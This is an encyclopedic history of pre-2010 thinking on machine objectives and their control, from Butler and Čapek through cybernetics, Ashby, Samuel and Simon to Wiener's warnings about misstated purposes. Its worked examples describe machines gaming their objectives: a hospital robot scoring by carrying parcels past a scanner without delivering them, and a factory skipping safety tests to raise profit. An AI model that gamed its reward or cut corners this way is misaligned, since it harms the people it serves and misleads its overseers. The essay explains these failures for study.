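# Ideas about machine goals and their control before 2010

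## What a machine goal is, and who wrote about it before 2010

A machine goal is a result that people build, program or train a machine to bring about. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, a chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate, and an autopilot keeps an aircraft on its heading. In each case somebody had to decide what the machine should achieve and express it in a form the machine could act on. AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people intend, got its name only in the mid-2010s. Novelists, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers had been writing about its problems under many other names since the 1860s.

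### The basic terms

A machine's *objective* is what people have built or trained it to bring about, whether or not they wanted exactly that. For a small robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards, the objective is for medicines to arrive at the right wards.

An *objective function* is a formula that scores outcomes, and the machine is designed to make the score as high as possible (or as low as possible, if the formula measures a cost). The robot's engineers might choose 10 points for each delivery, minus 1 point for each minute of driving. A night with 30 deliveries in 200 minutes then scores 100, and a night with 33 deliveries in 220 minutes scores 110. The second night scores higher even if the robot knocked over a drip stand, because the formula does not include collisions. The engineers can add a penalty of 50 points per collision, which lowers the second night's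 score to 60, but they first have to think of collisions and decide that one is as bad as five missed deliveries.

A *utility function* is an objective function that ranks all outcomes for a decision maker, so that the decision maker can choose by expected value when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the robot has two routes. The service corridor always takes 6 minutes. The lobby takes 4 minutes nine times out of ten, and 20 minutes the tenth time, when it is full of visitors. The lobby's average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 minutes, so a robot that minimises average time takes that route. Now suppose that the medicine spoils after 15 minutes. If the hospital values a delivery in 4 minutes at 100, one in 6 minutes at 98 and a spoiled one at 0, the lobby's expected value is 90 and the corridor's is 98, so the robot should take the corridor. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and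 the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this way of choosing its foundation by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

A robot that learns by trial and error may start without any such ranking. After each step it receives a number, the *reward*, and it learns to increase its reward over time. The total to increase is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the fourth step counts for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, at the start. Designers who use this method write down the reward and let training find the behaviour. The subtitle of Shapiro and Langley's *Separating Skills from Preference* (2002) calls this using learning "to program by reward". But the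 reward has to come from some measurement. If the hospital's robot earns 10 points whenever a scanner at the ward door reads the label on a parcel, it can earn them by carrying the parcel past the scanner without delivering it.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the machine does in each situation. For example, a robot's policy might be to drive to the charger if its battery is below 20 per cent, and otherwise to carry the oldest order. Training can produce a policy, but a programmer can also write one by hand, and then nothing inside the robot scores outcomes. To find the objective, one has to ask why the programmer chose those rules. Two different objective functions can also lead to the same behaviour on every ordinary night and different behaviour during a fire, so watching a robot behave well does not show which objective it has.

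### Three separate questions

The hospital has to choose what goal to give the robot, and more engineering will not settle that choice if its staff disagree. Pharmacists may want urgent drugs to go first, nurses may want quiet corridors at night, and the finance office may want fewer trips.

Once people agree on what they want, someone still has to put it into a form that a machine can act on, a task called *value specification*. The collision example shows one way this can go wrong and produce a *misstated objective*, one that differs from what the designers wanted. A machine that pursues such an objective well gives a bad result.

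The hospital also has to decide how people will stay in control if the goal, or the statement of it, turns out to be wrong. It might fit a stop button, cap the robot's speed or pay someone to watch a screen. These measures can work even when nobody knows what is wrong with the formula, but only if someone notices the trouble in time and can act.

A good answer to one of these three questions can leave the other two open. For example, a machine with a reliable stop button may still have a bad formula, and a flawless formula may still state a goal that the patients would never have chosen. Much of the older writing addresses only one of the questions, so readers can easily credit an author with more than the author attempted.

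### The name of the field, and why 2010 is a boundary

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the earliest uses of "alignment" in this sense to work from 2014 on, and "AI alignment" to around 2016. An answer in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the latter to a longer phrase, "the value alignment problem", in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took up the phrase, and it spread widely in 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum adopted it.

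It is unclear who coined the term. One participant in another LessWrong thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, recalls that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014. Another participant says they asked Russell at a public event and he denied coining it.

The term "value alignment" had appeared earlier, in Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002). They started from the principal-agent problem, the economists' name for the difficulty of delegating work to someone whose aims differ from one's own. Their principal is a user and their agent is a technological device with a limited range of perceptions and actions, so the two describe the problem in different terms. Shapiro and Schachter identified conditions required for trust between them, and proved by construction that these conditions can always be created. The paper received little notice. The person who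 wrote the LessWrong answer mentioning it counted 18 citations and could only guess whether Russell had drawn on it.

The field changed at about the same time as its name. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, places a break in 2012, when better hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the subject's move into the mainstream from 2013. People who wrote before 2010 did not have the name and, with a few exceptions at the very end, had no organisation devoted to the problem. This makes 2010 a reasonable place to stop, although no particular event marks it.

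### Who worked on these problems

The people who wrote about machine goals before 2010 included cyberneticists, the founders of AI and researchers in machine ethics. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its practitioners built and analysed devices that correct their own errors. Alan Turing and other founders of AI wrote about where thinking machines might lead while designing the first ones. Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral rules or moral judgement into machines. *Timeline of AI safety* credits the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop and dates the field's definition to a 2005 symposium.

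Three other professions seldom appear in histories of AI risk. Control theorists work out how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, to minimize a chosen measure, called the cost. Decision theorists study choice under uncertainty, including how to find out a person's utility function by asking questions. Human-factors engineers study how operators and equipment work together, and how an operator's attention changes when the equipment does most of the work. The pre-2000 entries in *Timeline of AI safety* are stories, essays and forecasts about very capable machines, with nothing from these three professions.

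| Group | Main period | Typical method | Where they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelists and essayists | 1860s–1980s | Fiction, satire | Newspapers, theatres, magazines, novels |
| Cyberneticians | 1940s–1960s | Argument from the theory of feedback; small working devices | Books for a general public, science journals |
| AI's founders | 1950s–1980s | Argument, working programs | Philosophy and computing journals, radio talks, laboratory memos |
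| Control and decision theorists | 1940s–1990s | Proof, numerical optimisation, structured interviews | Journals of engineering, statistics and operations research |
| Human-factors engineers | 1950s–2000s | Experiments with operators, study of accidents | Ergonomics and engineering journals, government reports |
| Researchers on learning and evolving programs | 1950s–2000s | Working programs, observation of what they did | Conference proceedings on machine learning and artificial life |
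| Machine ethicists | 1987–2009 | Philosophical analysis, prototypes | *AI Magazine*, symposium papers, academic books |
| Futurists around the Singularity Institute | 2000–2009 | Argument, thought experiments | Websites, mailing lists, blogs, edited volumes |

The periods are approximate and the groups overlap. Wiener was both a control theorist and a cybernetician, and von Neumann, who helped found modern decision theory, also wrote about machines that build other machines. Even so, the last column partly explains why the record is so scattered. An engineer who read about chemical plants had little reason to open a philosophy journal, and neither engineers nor philosophers were likely to follow a futurist mailing list.

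### Butler and Čapek

Histories of AI risk, including Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, often begin with the English writer Samuel Butler. In June 1863 Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" to *The Press* of Christchurch, signed "Cellarius". The letter, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, applies the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argues that machines evolve according to their usefulness to people, as plants and animals evolve by natural selection. People keep and improve the useful types and give them ever more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He predicts that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

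Butler expects this servitude to be comfortable. The machines will treat people well because they need people to fuel them, repair them and above all reproduce them, since machines cannot yet make machines unaided. The letter nevertheless ends with a call to destroy every machine. If that is impossible, Butler adds, the servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how seriously to take this, since he goes on to present the subject "gratis to the members of the Philosophical Society". The letter later grew into the novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872, and Butler recalls in the preface that the letter was the first part written. The novel describes a country whose people destroyed their more recent machines after a scholar persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race.

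In Butler's letter, people hand power to machines by improving them, one step at a time, for their own convenience. Nobody gives the machines a goal, and Butler imagines these future rulers as minds with "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". In the terms above, Butler's warning is about control, and it would apply equally to machines that did exactly what their makers asked.

Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, reached a far larger public. Čapek wrote it in 1920, it opened in Prague early in 1921, and a heavily altered English translation followed in 1923 (Jerz, 1999). His brother Josef supplied the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, drudgery. The Robots are living bodies made in a factory, without metal parts. In the English version they have at first "no will of their own", and they keep working until someone blows a whistle.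 Governments buy them as soldiers, and the soldiers massacre civilians, apparently on orders. Later the Robots organise, declare humanity their enemy and kill everyone except one builder.

The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr Gall, the factory's head of research, confesses that he secretly changed the "irritability" of a few hundred Robots because Helena, the manager's wife, hoped that Robots would hate people less if they were more human. Busman, the business manager, replies that this makes one altered Robot in a million, and blames the number of Robots the factory has sold to meet demand. Neither blames a badly worded order. To keep control, the managers count on the secret manufacturing formula, without which the Robots will die out, and they plan a new line of "National Robots" of different languages who will hate one another. The first plan fails because Helena has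 burned the formula, and the revolt reaches the island before they can try the second.

One passing detail comes closer to the design of goals. Dr Gall is making "pain nerves" for the Robots, because a Robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine and break its fingers. Pain works much like a negative reward, a signal that the makers add to change what the worker does next. Čapek does not develop the idea. According to Jerz, he complained that critics paid too much attention to the Robots, and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

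### The claim that nothing was done for decades

Fear of replacement by machines is thus old and well documented, but Shen, Jin and colleagues at Tianjin University (2023) describe a long gap in research. Their survey, *Large Language Model Alignment*, begins its history with Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes people put into machines, moves directly to Russell in 2014, and states that in between "essentially no research has been conducted". They argue that AI was too weak for anyone to feel the urgency, and that researchers were occupied with making it work at all. They date the first discussions and articles to 2012 and report that by 2017 the yearly number of papers had grown from fewer than 20 to more than 400.

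Burden's version is milder. Burden acknowledges that people thought about the subject throughout the twentieth century, but calls most of that thought extremely speculative and dates the start of formal work to the 2000s, with the Singularity Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Which early work counts as alignment research depends on the definition. Jha and colleagues find three ideals behind the modern term: that a system reliably does the task people give it, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable system does not pursue effects people would not want, including a takeover. Only a few candidates from before 2000 qualify if the definition is limited to the third ideal. Including the first would also admit much of control engineering and make the claim of Shen and colleagues false, but that definition is too broad because it would count every improvement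 to a thermostat as alignment research.

A fairer test lies between the two and has two conditions. Someone before 2010 must have gone beyond warnings and produced a proof, a working program, an experiment or a systematic survey. That result must also concern how a machine's objective is chosen, stated or controlled, rather than how well the machine achieves it. Shapiro and Schachter's 2002 proof meets both conditions. A single paper with 18 citations is still compatible with the claim of "essentially no research", but a body of such work from several fields and decades would refute it.

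## What it meant to say a machine has a purpose

In the early 1940s many scientists distrusted the word "purpose" because explaining an event by its purpose seemed to mean that a future state, the goal, had caused it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave the word a meaning that avoids this problem and fits both animals and machines. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist and Julian Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

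### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues study what affects a thing and what it changes around it, and ignore its internal structure. They count behaviour as active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

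A clock fails this test even though somebody made it for a purpose, because its hands go round without working toward any final condition. A gun fails too, since its owner can fire it at random. A torpedo that steers itself to its target passes.

The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under *negative feedback*, in which a system measures how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce this error. A snake's strike at a frog has a goal but is not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on theories of purpose, attributes this confusion to the use of "feedback" for both a signal from the goal that starts a movement, as in the snake's strike, and signals from the goal that keep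 adjusting it, as in teleological behaviour. In both cases, the signal and the error exist in the present, so nothing in the future has to act as a cause.

Suppose a gun points at 20 degrees and its target is at 40 degrees. The error is 20 degrees. If the gun's motor corrects a share *k* of the error each second, the error after one second is (1 − *k*) times what it was before.

| Share corrected (*k*) | Error at start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
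|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 20 | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 2.2 | 20 | −24 | 28.8 | −34.6 |

With *k* = 1.5 the gun overshoots but still settles. With *k* = 2.2 each correction is so large that the swings grow and the gun never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, so their definition led to a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

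If the target moves 4 degrees per second, a gun with *k* = 0.5 settles 8 degrees behind it, because at that distance each correction only makes up for the target's latest movement. Adding 4 degrees to each correction removes the lag. The paper calls this predictive behaviour and gives the example of a cat that runs to where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes what the paper calls second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both.

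### The objections of Taylor and Jonas

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) pointed out that even a static object "behaves" if other things move around it, since its relation to its surroundings changes. Taylor also complained that the definitions leave "correlation" undefined. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and nearly any outcome meets that condition. For example, when a clock runs down at five past twelve, its hands stop in a definite relation to the dial, and an observer could call that the clock's goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

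His other main objection concerns goals that do not exist. As Nahas explains, a knight may spend his life looking for the Holy Grail, but if there is no Grail, he cannot reach a final condition in relation to it, and it cannot send him signals. To say what the knight is doing, one has to mention something inside him, such as his idea of the Grail.

Engineers can give a machine a target that does not yet exist in its surroundings. A thermostat in a cold room, for example, works toward 20 degrees because somebody has set the dial. But explaining the goal by the dial gives up the purely external view, since an observer now has to look at the dial or work out its setting from what the heating does. The external view also leaves the goal ambiguous. In 1943 German submarines began to use torpedoes that steered by the sound of a ship's propellers, and Allied ships responded by towing noise-makers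 behind them. Until a torpedo met a noise-maker, its path fitted both the goal "reach the ship" and the goal "reach the loudest noise". Later researchers faced the same ambiguity when they tried to infer objectives from behaviour.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They maintained that science can use the notion of purpose only if people can recognise it from the act itself. In their best example, a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. Gary Cziko quotes the example in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of his book on behaviour, *The Things We Do*.

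It may make no difference to someone predicting where the car will go next, and this is the strength of their position. Their response to the charge that the definition is too wide was weaker. According to Nahas, they revised their scheme to admit passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle, which made the category wider still. Taylor answered that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief, perhaps unconscious, that the behaviour will help bring it about. His account easily covers the search for the Grail, but it gives an engineer no way to tell whether a torpedo's behaviour is purposeful.

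In 1953 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. Nahas reconstructs the argument from the example of a ship and its pilot. Most people would say that the purpose of the voyage belongs to the pilot, not to the combination of pilot, rudder and engine. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the cyberneticist has to say that the purpose belongs to the whole assembly, and by the same reasoning that it already did when the pilot was steering. Keeping to a course is also only a means to an end. A pilot under orders works much like the device, but then the commander's purpose needs explaining, and so on up the chain until one reaches somebody who wants something for its own sake. Jonas held that only living things can end the chain, because an organism has to keep taking in and using material to survive, so its existence depends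 on what it does.

Jonas may well be right that a torpedo serves a purpose without having one, but this does not make torpedoes safer, because a machine can pursue an objective well without wanting anything. The distinction matters more for responsibility. If the machine only serves a purpose, someone else has to answer for what it does.

### Ashby's homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, around the idea of survival. He finished it in 1948 and described it at length in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby started from *essential variables*, his term for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. He considered behavior adaptive if it kept these variables within their limits. On this view, a goal is a range of acceptable states.

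The homeostat consisted of four electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top whose angle represented one variable. Every unit sent current to the other three and back to itself, so each magnet's movement affected all the others. A stepping switch in each unit could change the strength and direction of a connection. It had 25 positions, which Ashby had wired using a table of random numbers. The switch moved only when the unit's magnet went past a limit on either side of the centre, and then it stepped to a new position every few seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

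In a version with one variable, suppose that the machine multiplies the variable by a number *a* at each step, and that the limits are −10 and 10. The variable starts at 4 and *a* is −1.5, so it goes to −6, 9 and then −13.5. This is outside the limits, so the switch steps, and the new *a* happens to be 1.2. The variable goes to −16.2 and the switch steps again, this time to 0.5. The next values are −8.1 and −4.05, and the switch stops. A setting of 0.1 would have steadied the variable faster, but the machine does not compare settings and stays at the first one that keeps the variable within the limits.

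Ashby could reverse a connection while the machine was running, so that a current that had steadied a magnet now pushed it further out. The switches then stepped until they found a combination that was stable again. He had not programmed any response to that fault, and he regarded this as the machine's main achievement. Its main weakness was how long such a search takes. If twenty conditions must all hold at once, and a random setting meets each half the time, the search needs about a million tries on average. Ashby recognised the problem and argued that a large system has to adapt part by part.

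The homeostat would not have satisfied Jonas. Nahas notes that at a conference in 1952 Ashby described an organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive, but then compared this to keeping the readings on a ship's dials within a range. A ship's existence does not depend on its dials, and the homeostat was not harmed when a magnet swung too far. Ashby had chosen the limits, and the machine found a way to stay within them. Even so, it is a good early candidate under the two conditions at the end of the previous section, because it was a working device and it tested a particular form that a goal can take.

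### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, went further in letting a machine change its own standards. In a 1959 article he described a program that learned to play checkers. It looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose its move on the assumption that each side would always pick the move best for itself. The score came from an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Samuel used a weighted sum:

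score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a feature of the board, such as one side's lead in pieces, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and replaced the ones that proved least useful.

The program adjusted the weights by comparing two estimates of the same position, one made before looking ahead and one made after. The second is usually better because it takes into account some of what could happen next. Suppose that a lead in pieces has weight 8, a lead in available moves has weight 2 and a lead in the centre of the board has weight 1. The program is level on pieces, has three more moves available than its opponent and is one piece behind in the centre. Before looking ahead, it scores the position as 8 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. After looking ahead, it finds that the best position it can reach scores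 only 1, so its first estimate was 4 too high.

A simple rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error multiplied by the feature's value. With a fraction of 0.05, the weight for available moves becomes 2 + 0.05 × (−4) × 3 = 1.4, and the weight for the centre becomes 1 + 0.05 × (−4) × (−1) = 1.2. The position now scores 1.4 × 3 − 1.2 = 3, which is closer to 1. Samuel's own procedure was less direct. It recorded how well each feature's sign agreed with the sign of the error, and derived the weights from these correlations.

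Samuel's program practised by playing against a copy of itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from a way of playing that had stopped improving. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play a computer could learn to play better than the person who had written the program.

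Samuel did not let the program change the rules of the game, the list of possible features, the method of looking ahead, or the weight for a lead in pieces. He fixed that weight because the learning rule only makes first estimates agree with later ones, and a formula that scored every position as zero would meet that requirement perfectly but be useless. The fixed weight tied the scores to something that usually goes with winning. If Samuel had given it the opposite sign, the same procedure would have tended to produce a program that gives its pieces away.

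The program therefore learned how to judge positions, while Samuel decided what counted as doing well. He and Jonas would probably have agreed on this point, and it lay behind Samuel's later dispute with Wiener. The separation was incomplete, because a large enough weight on another feature could outweigh the lead in pieces, and the program would then sacrifice pieces for something Samuel had meant only as a hint.

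### Stopping at good enough

Samuel's program always chose the move with the highest score it could find. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, doubted that animals or people choose this way. His article "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956) describes an imaginary, simple creature that needs only food. It wanders a network of branching paths where food is scarce, and it can see a few moves ahead. When it sees food, it goes there and eats. Otherwise, it keeps wandering.

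Simon worked out how likely such a creature is to starve. Let *p* be the share of points with food, *d* the number of paths leading on from each point, *v* the number of moves it can see ahead, and *H* the number of moves it can make between meals. Each move brings about *d*ᵛ new points into view, and the creature must spot food while it still has enough energy to get there. The chance that it fails is roughly

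(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*) × *d*ᵛ)

Suppose one point in a thousand has food, five paths lead on from each point, and the creature sees three moves ahead and can go 63 moves without eating. It then sees about 125 new points per move for 60 moves, and its chance of starving before the next meal is about 1 in 1,800, even though it never compares one heap of food with another. Simon showed that a creature with several needs can manage in a similar way, without a utility function, by attending to one need at a time. He called taking the first option that is good enough *satisficing*. Ashby's homeostat did much the same when it kept the first setting that brought its magnets back within their limits.

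The difference between maximising and satisficing matters most when the objective is wrong. The hospital robot from the previous section could earn points by carrying the same parcel back and forth past the scanner at the ward door. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 plans for the night. Ten exploit the scanner, and each scores above 500. The other 990 do not exploit it, and none of them scores above 120. Among these, 190 score at least 90, including 10 that score at least 105.

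A robot that maximises its score is certain to exploit the scanner. If it instead tries plans at random and accepts the first to score at least 90, it has 200 acceptable plans, 10 of which exploit the scanner, so the risk is 5 per cent. Raising the threshold to 105 leaves 20 acceptable plans and increases the risk to 50 per cent. At a threshold of 130, only plans that exploit the scanner are left.

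Satisficing reduces the damage from a faulty formula, without repairing it, if people set a modest target and few of the plans that meet it are bad. However low the target, a robot that tries the easiest plans first will settle on carrying a parcel past the scanner if that is the easiest plan. The robot can also start maximising again if it must be as sure as possible of reaching its target. If the scanner sometimes misreads labels, the robot always has a reason to make one more pass to be surer of reaching 90 points.

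## Objectives that are stated wrongly and carried out exactly

With Samuel's fixed weight and Ashby's limits, the designer set the standard of success and the machine worked out how to meet it. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about what happens if the standard is wrong. *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Shen and colleagues begin their history of alignment with this warning.

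### Wiener's argument

Wiener began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Many people concluded from this that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, and so dismissed Butler's prediction. Wiener's counterexample was Samuel's checkers program, whose tactics could surprise the people who played it. Wiener thought that designers who program machines this way don't effectively understand many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions.

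His argument about purposes comes near the end of the article. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person and a machine are foreign to each other, so they share a purpose only as far as the person has communicated it.
2. If this communication is incomplete, the results will be unsatisfactory.
3. Some machines act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete.
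4. Therefore, people who use such a machine had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

On this argument, a misstated purpose may still do little harm if the owner can see that something is going wrong and correct it. To do that, the owner needs information about the machine as well as a switch to stop it. Wiener compares an owner without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may work well, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position.

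Wiener writes "if" in the second premise, though his examples suggest that he thought communication was usually incomplete. If it is always incomplete, nobody can meet the demand in the conclusion, and the argument becomes one against building machines that act quickly and irrevocably at all. If it is sometimes complete enough, people need a way to tell when, but the article gives no method for checking a purpose before handing it to a machine. Wiener ends by urging scientists to use their imagination to foresee where new techniques may lead.

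The second premise is also too strong, because an omission matters only if the machine can affect what was left out. The more a machine can do, the more its objective has to cover. Nobody needs to tell a chess program not to damage furniture, because it can only choose moves. The hospital robot can collide with things, so it mattered that its formula left out collisions.

### The war game, the bottle factory and the monkey's paw

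Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because the number needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on a war game, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

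The score causes trouble because it was written for a different use. A war game for officers can leave out the value of their country's own cities because the officers already know they are supposed to protect them. A machine trained on the same game has only the score to guide it. Learning programs later found policies that exploited such omissions, in games and simulations with much lower stakes.

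In one sentence, the article describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner by filling his stores with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

For example, suppose the factory can make 1,000,000 bottles a month for 10p each and sells them all for 15p each, which earns the owner £50,000 a month. Then many customers switch to cartons, and demand at 15p falls to 400,000 bottles. The machine has the goal of making as many bottles as possible, so it continues at full capacity. Every month the factory spends £100,000, takes in £60,000 and adds 600,000 bottles to its stock. An owner with £220,000 in the bank runs out of money in the middle of the sixth month, with about 3.3 million bottles unsold.

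He could try to prevent this by choosing a different objective. Suppose the machine can also set the price at 15p or 5p, and customers will buy all 1,000,000 bottles at 5p. The table shows what the machine does after demand has fallen.

| What the machine maximises | What it does each month | Result for the owner each month |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles made | Makes 1,000,000 and sells 400,000 at 15p | Loses £40,000 |
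| Bottles sold | Makes 1,000,000 and sells them all at 5p | Loses £50,000 |
| Profit | Makes 400,000 and sells them all at 15p | Earns £20,000 |
| Profit, if the machine can skip a 1p test for cracked glass | Makes 400,000 without testing them and sells them all at 15p | Earns £24,000, and some customers get cracked bottles |

Counting sales, the obvious correction, increases the loss. Profit works well as an objective until the machine also gains control over something the owner cares about but the formula leaves out.

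The machine takes more than five months to ruin the factory's owner, who could have stopped it on any day. He loses £40,000 a month until he notices, so a monthly count of the stock would have saved him even with the original objective. The example therefore supports Wiener's point about missing information better than his point about speed.

Wiener's third case is "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs. The paw is a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three people. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works reports that the machinery has killed the young man. The company accepts no responsibility but offers £200 in consolation. The parents wish for their son to come back, a ghost knocks at the door, and they use the last wish to send it away.

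The father gets exactly the sum he asked for, and the harm comes from how he gets it, which his wish did not specify. Unlike the factory owner, he named the right quantity, and stating the sum more precisely would not have saved his son.

The story is an unfair model of a machine, because very few of the many ways a family could receive £200 involve a death. A holy man enchanted the paw to teach people not to defy fate, which explains why it grants the wish in a terrible way. A machine that merely takes its instructions literally has no such purpose. With a machine, the risk depends on how many of the available methods are bad and on whether the bad ones are easier or score higher, as with the hospital robot's plans for the night. Wiener also mentions the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. That tale illustrates a different danger, because the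 genie understands the fisherman and wants him dead.

### How the argument changed between 1950 and 1964

Wiener also used these stories in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a book for general readers that he revised heavily in 1954. In the revised edition, the father wishes for a hundred pounds. Wiener's main complaint there is that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He describes an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but had no particular interest in the music and wanted only to work on the mechanism.

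That complaint concerns the choice of a goal. In the 1960 argument, people are mostly assumed to have a purpose, and the question is whether they have conveyed it to the machine. This made the argument sharper, but it dropped the possibility that the machine's owner does not know what he wants.

In 1954 Wiener also described separate dangers from machines that learn and machines that cannot. He compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it is "completely literal-minded". He warned that people should let it decide their conduct only after they have examined the laws by which it acts. He compared a machine that learns to the genie, because it need not make the decisions that people would have made or would accept.

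He drew a practical distinction for designers of learning machines between building in a *preference*, which makes some behaviour more likely, and building in a *constraint*, which the machine cannot change. If the rules of chess are not constraints, a learning machine may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. Samuel made the same kind of choice when he fixed the rules of checkers and the weight given to a lead in pieces. Constraints keep a machine at its stated task, but a designer cannot use them to check whether that task is the right one.

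Wiener was less worried about the machines themselves in 1954 than later. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed one of his books in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would predict people's behavior and help the state rule them. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, and that the real danger came from people who might use it to control others. He extended the point to armies, corporations and government bureaus, calling them machines of flesh and blood that also give the right answers only to people who ask the right questions. By 1960 he was writing that the dominance of machines that Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer". Samuel's program probably helps explain the change, since in 1954 Wiener had thought it too early to design a chess machine that learned.

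In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener concluded that learning machines would also carry out their goals literally. Like magic, they would grant "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". If the military wants a machine to win a war game without destroying its own side, the definition of victory has to include survival. Wiener writes that a system learns if it adjusts how it works to do better by some criterion of merit. The criterion stays fixed, as it does in Samuel's program, so a machine that learns well will get better at meeting it even if it is a bad one.

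The book also gives reasons why people leave things out of an objective. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so estimates of the damage were guesswork. Wiener pointed out that those who guessed low could present themselves as patriots, while generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if such a war made no sense. People who program a war game under these pressures are likely to "forget to mention that the son should survive". He also suspected that some people like machines because they can blame them for terrible decisions. If he was right, more careful wording would not be enough, because some of those who write the objective have an interest in leaving it incomplete.

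Engineers at the time put great hope in fail-safe devices, which make equipment fail harmlessly. For example, a pump can be designed to empty itself instead of exploding. Wiener accepted that such devices work against a danger people already understand, but thought they do little against one nobody has recognised. He added that vague ideas about human purposes had done relatively little harm in the past only because people lacked the technical power to carry them out.

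Wiener came closest to a method in his discussion of machine translation. A translating machine that learns needs a criterion of a good translation, which is hard to write down as formal rules. The alternative is for someone or something to judge the result without such rules. Wiener suggested having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translate it back. A person would then check whether the final text was recognisably equivalent to the original.

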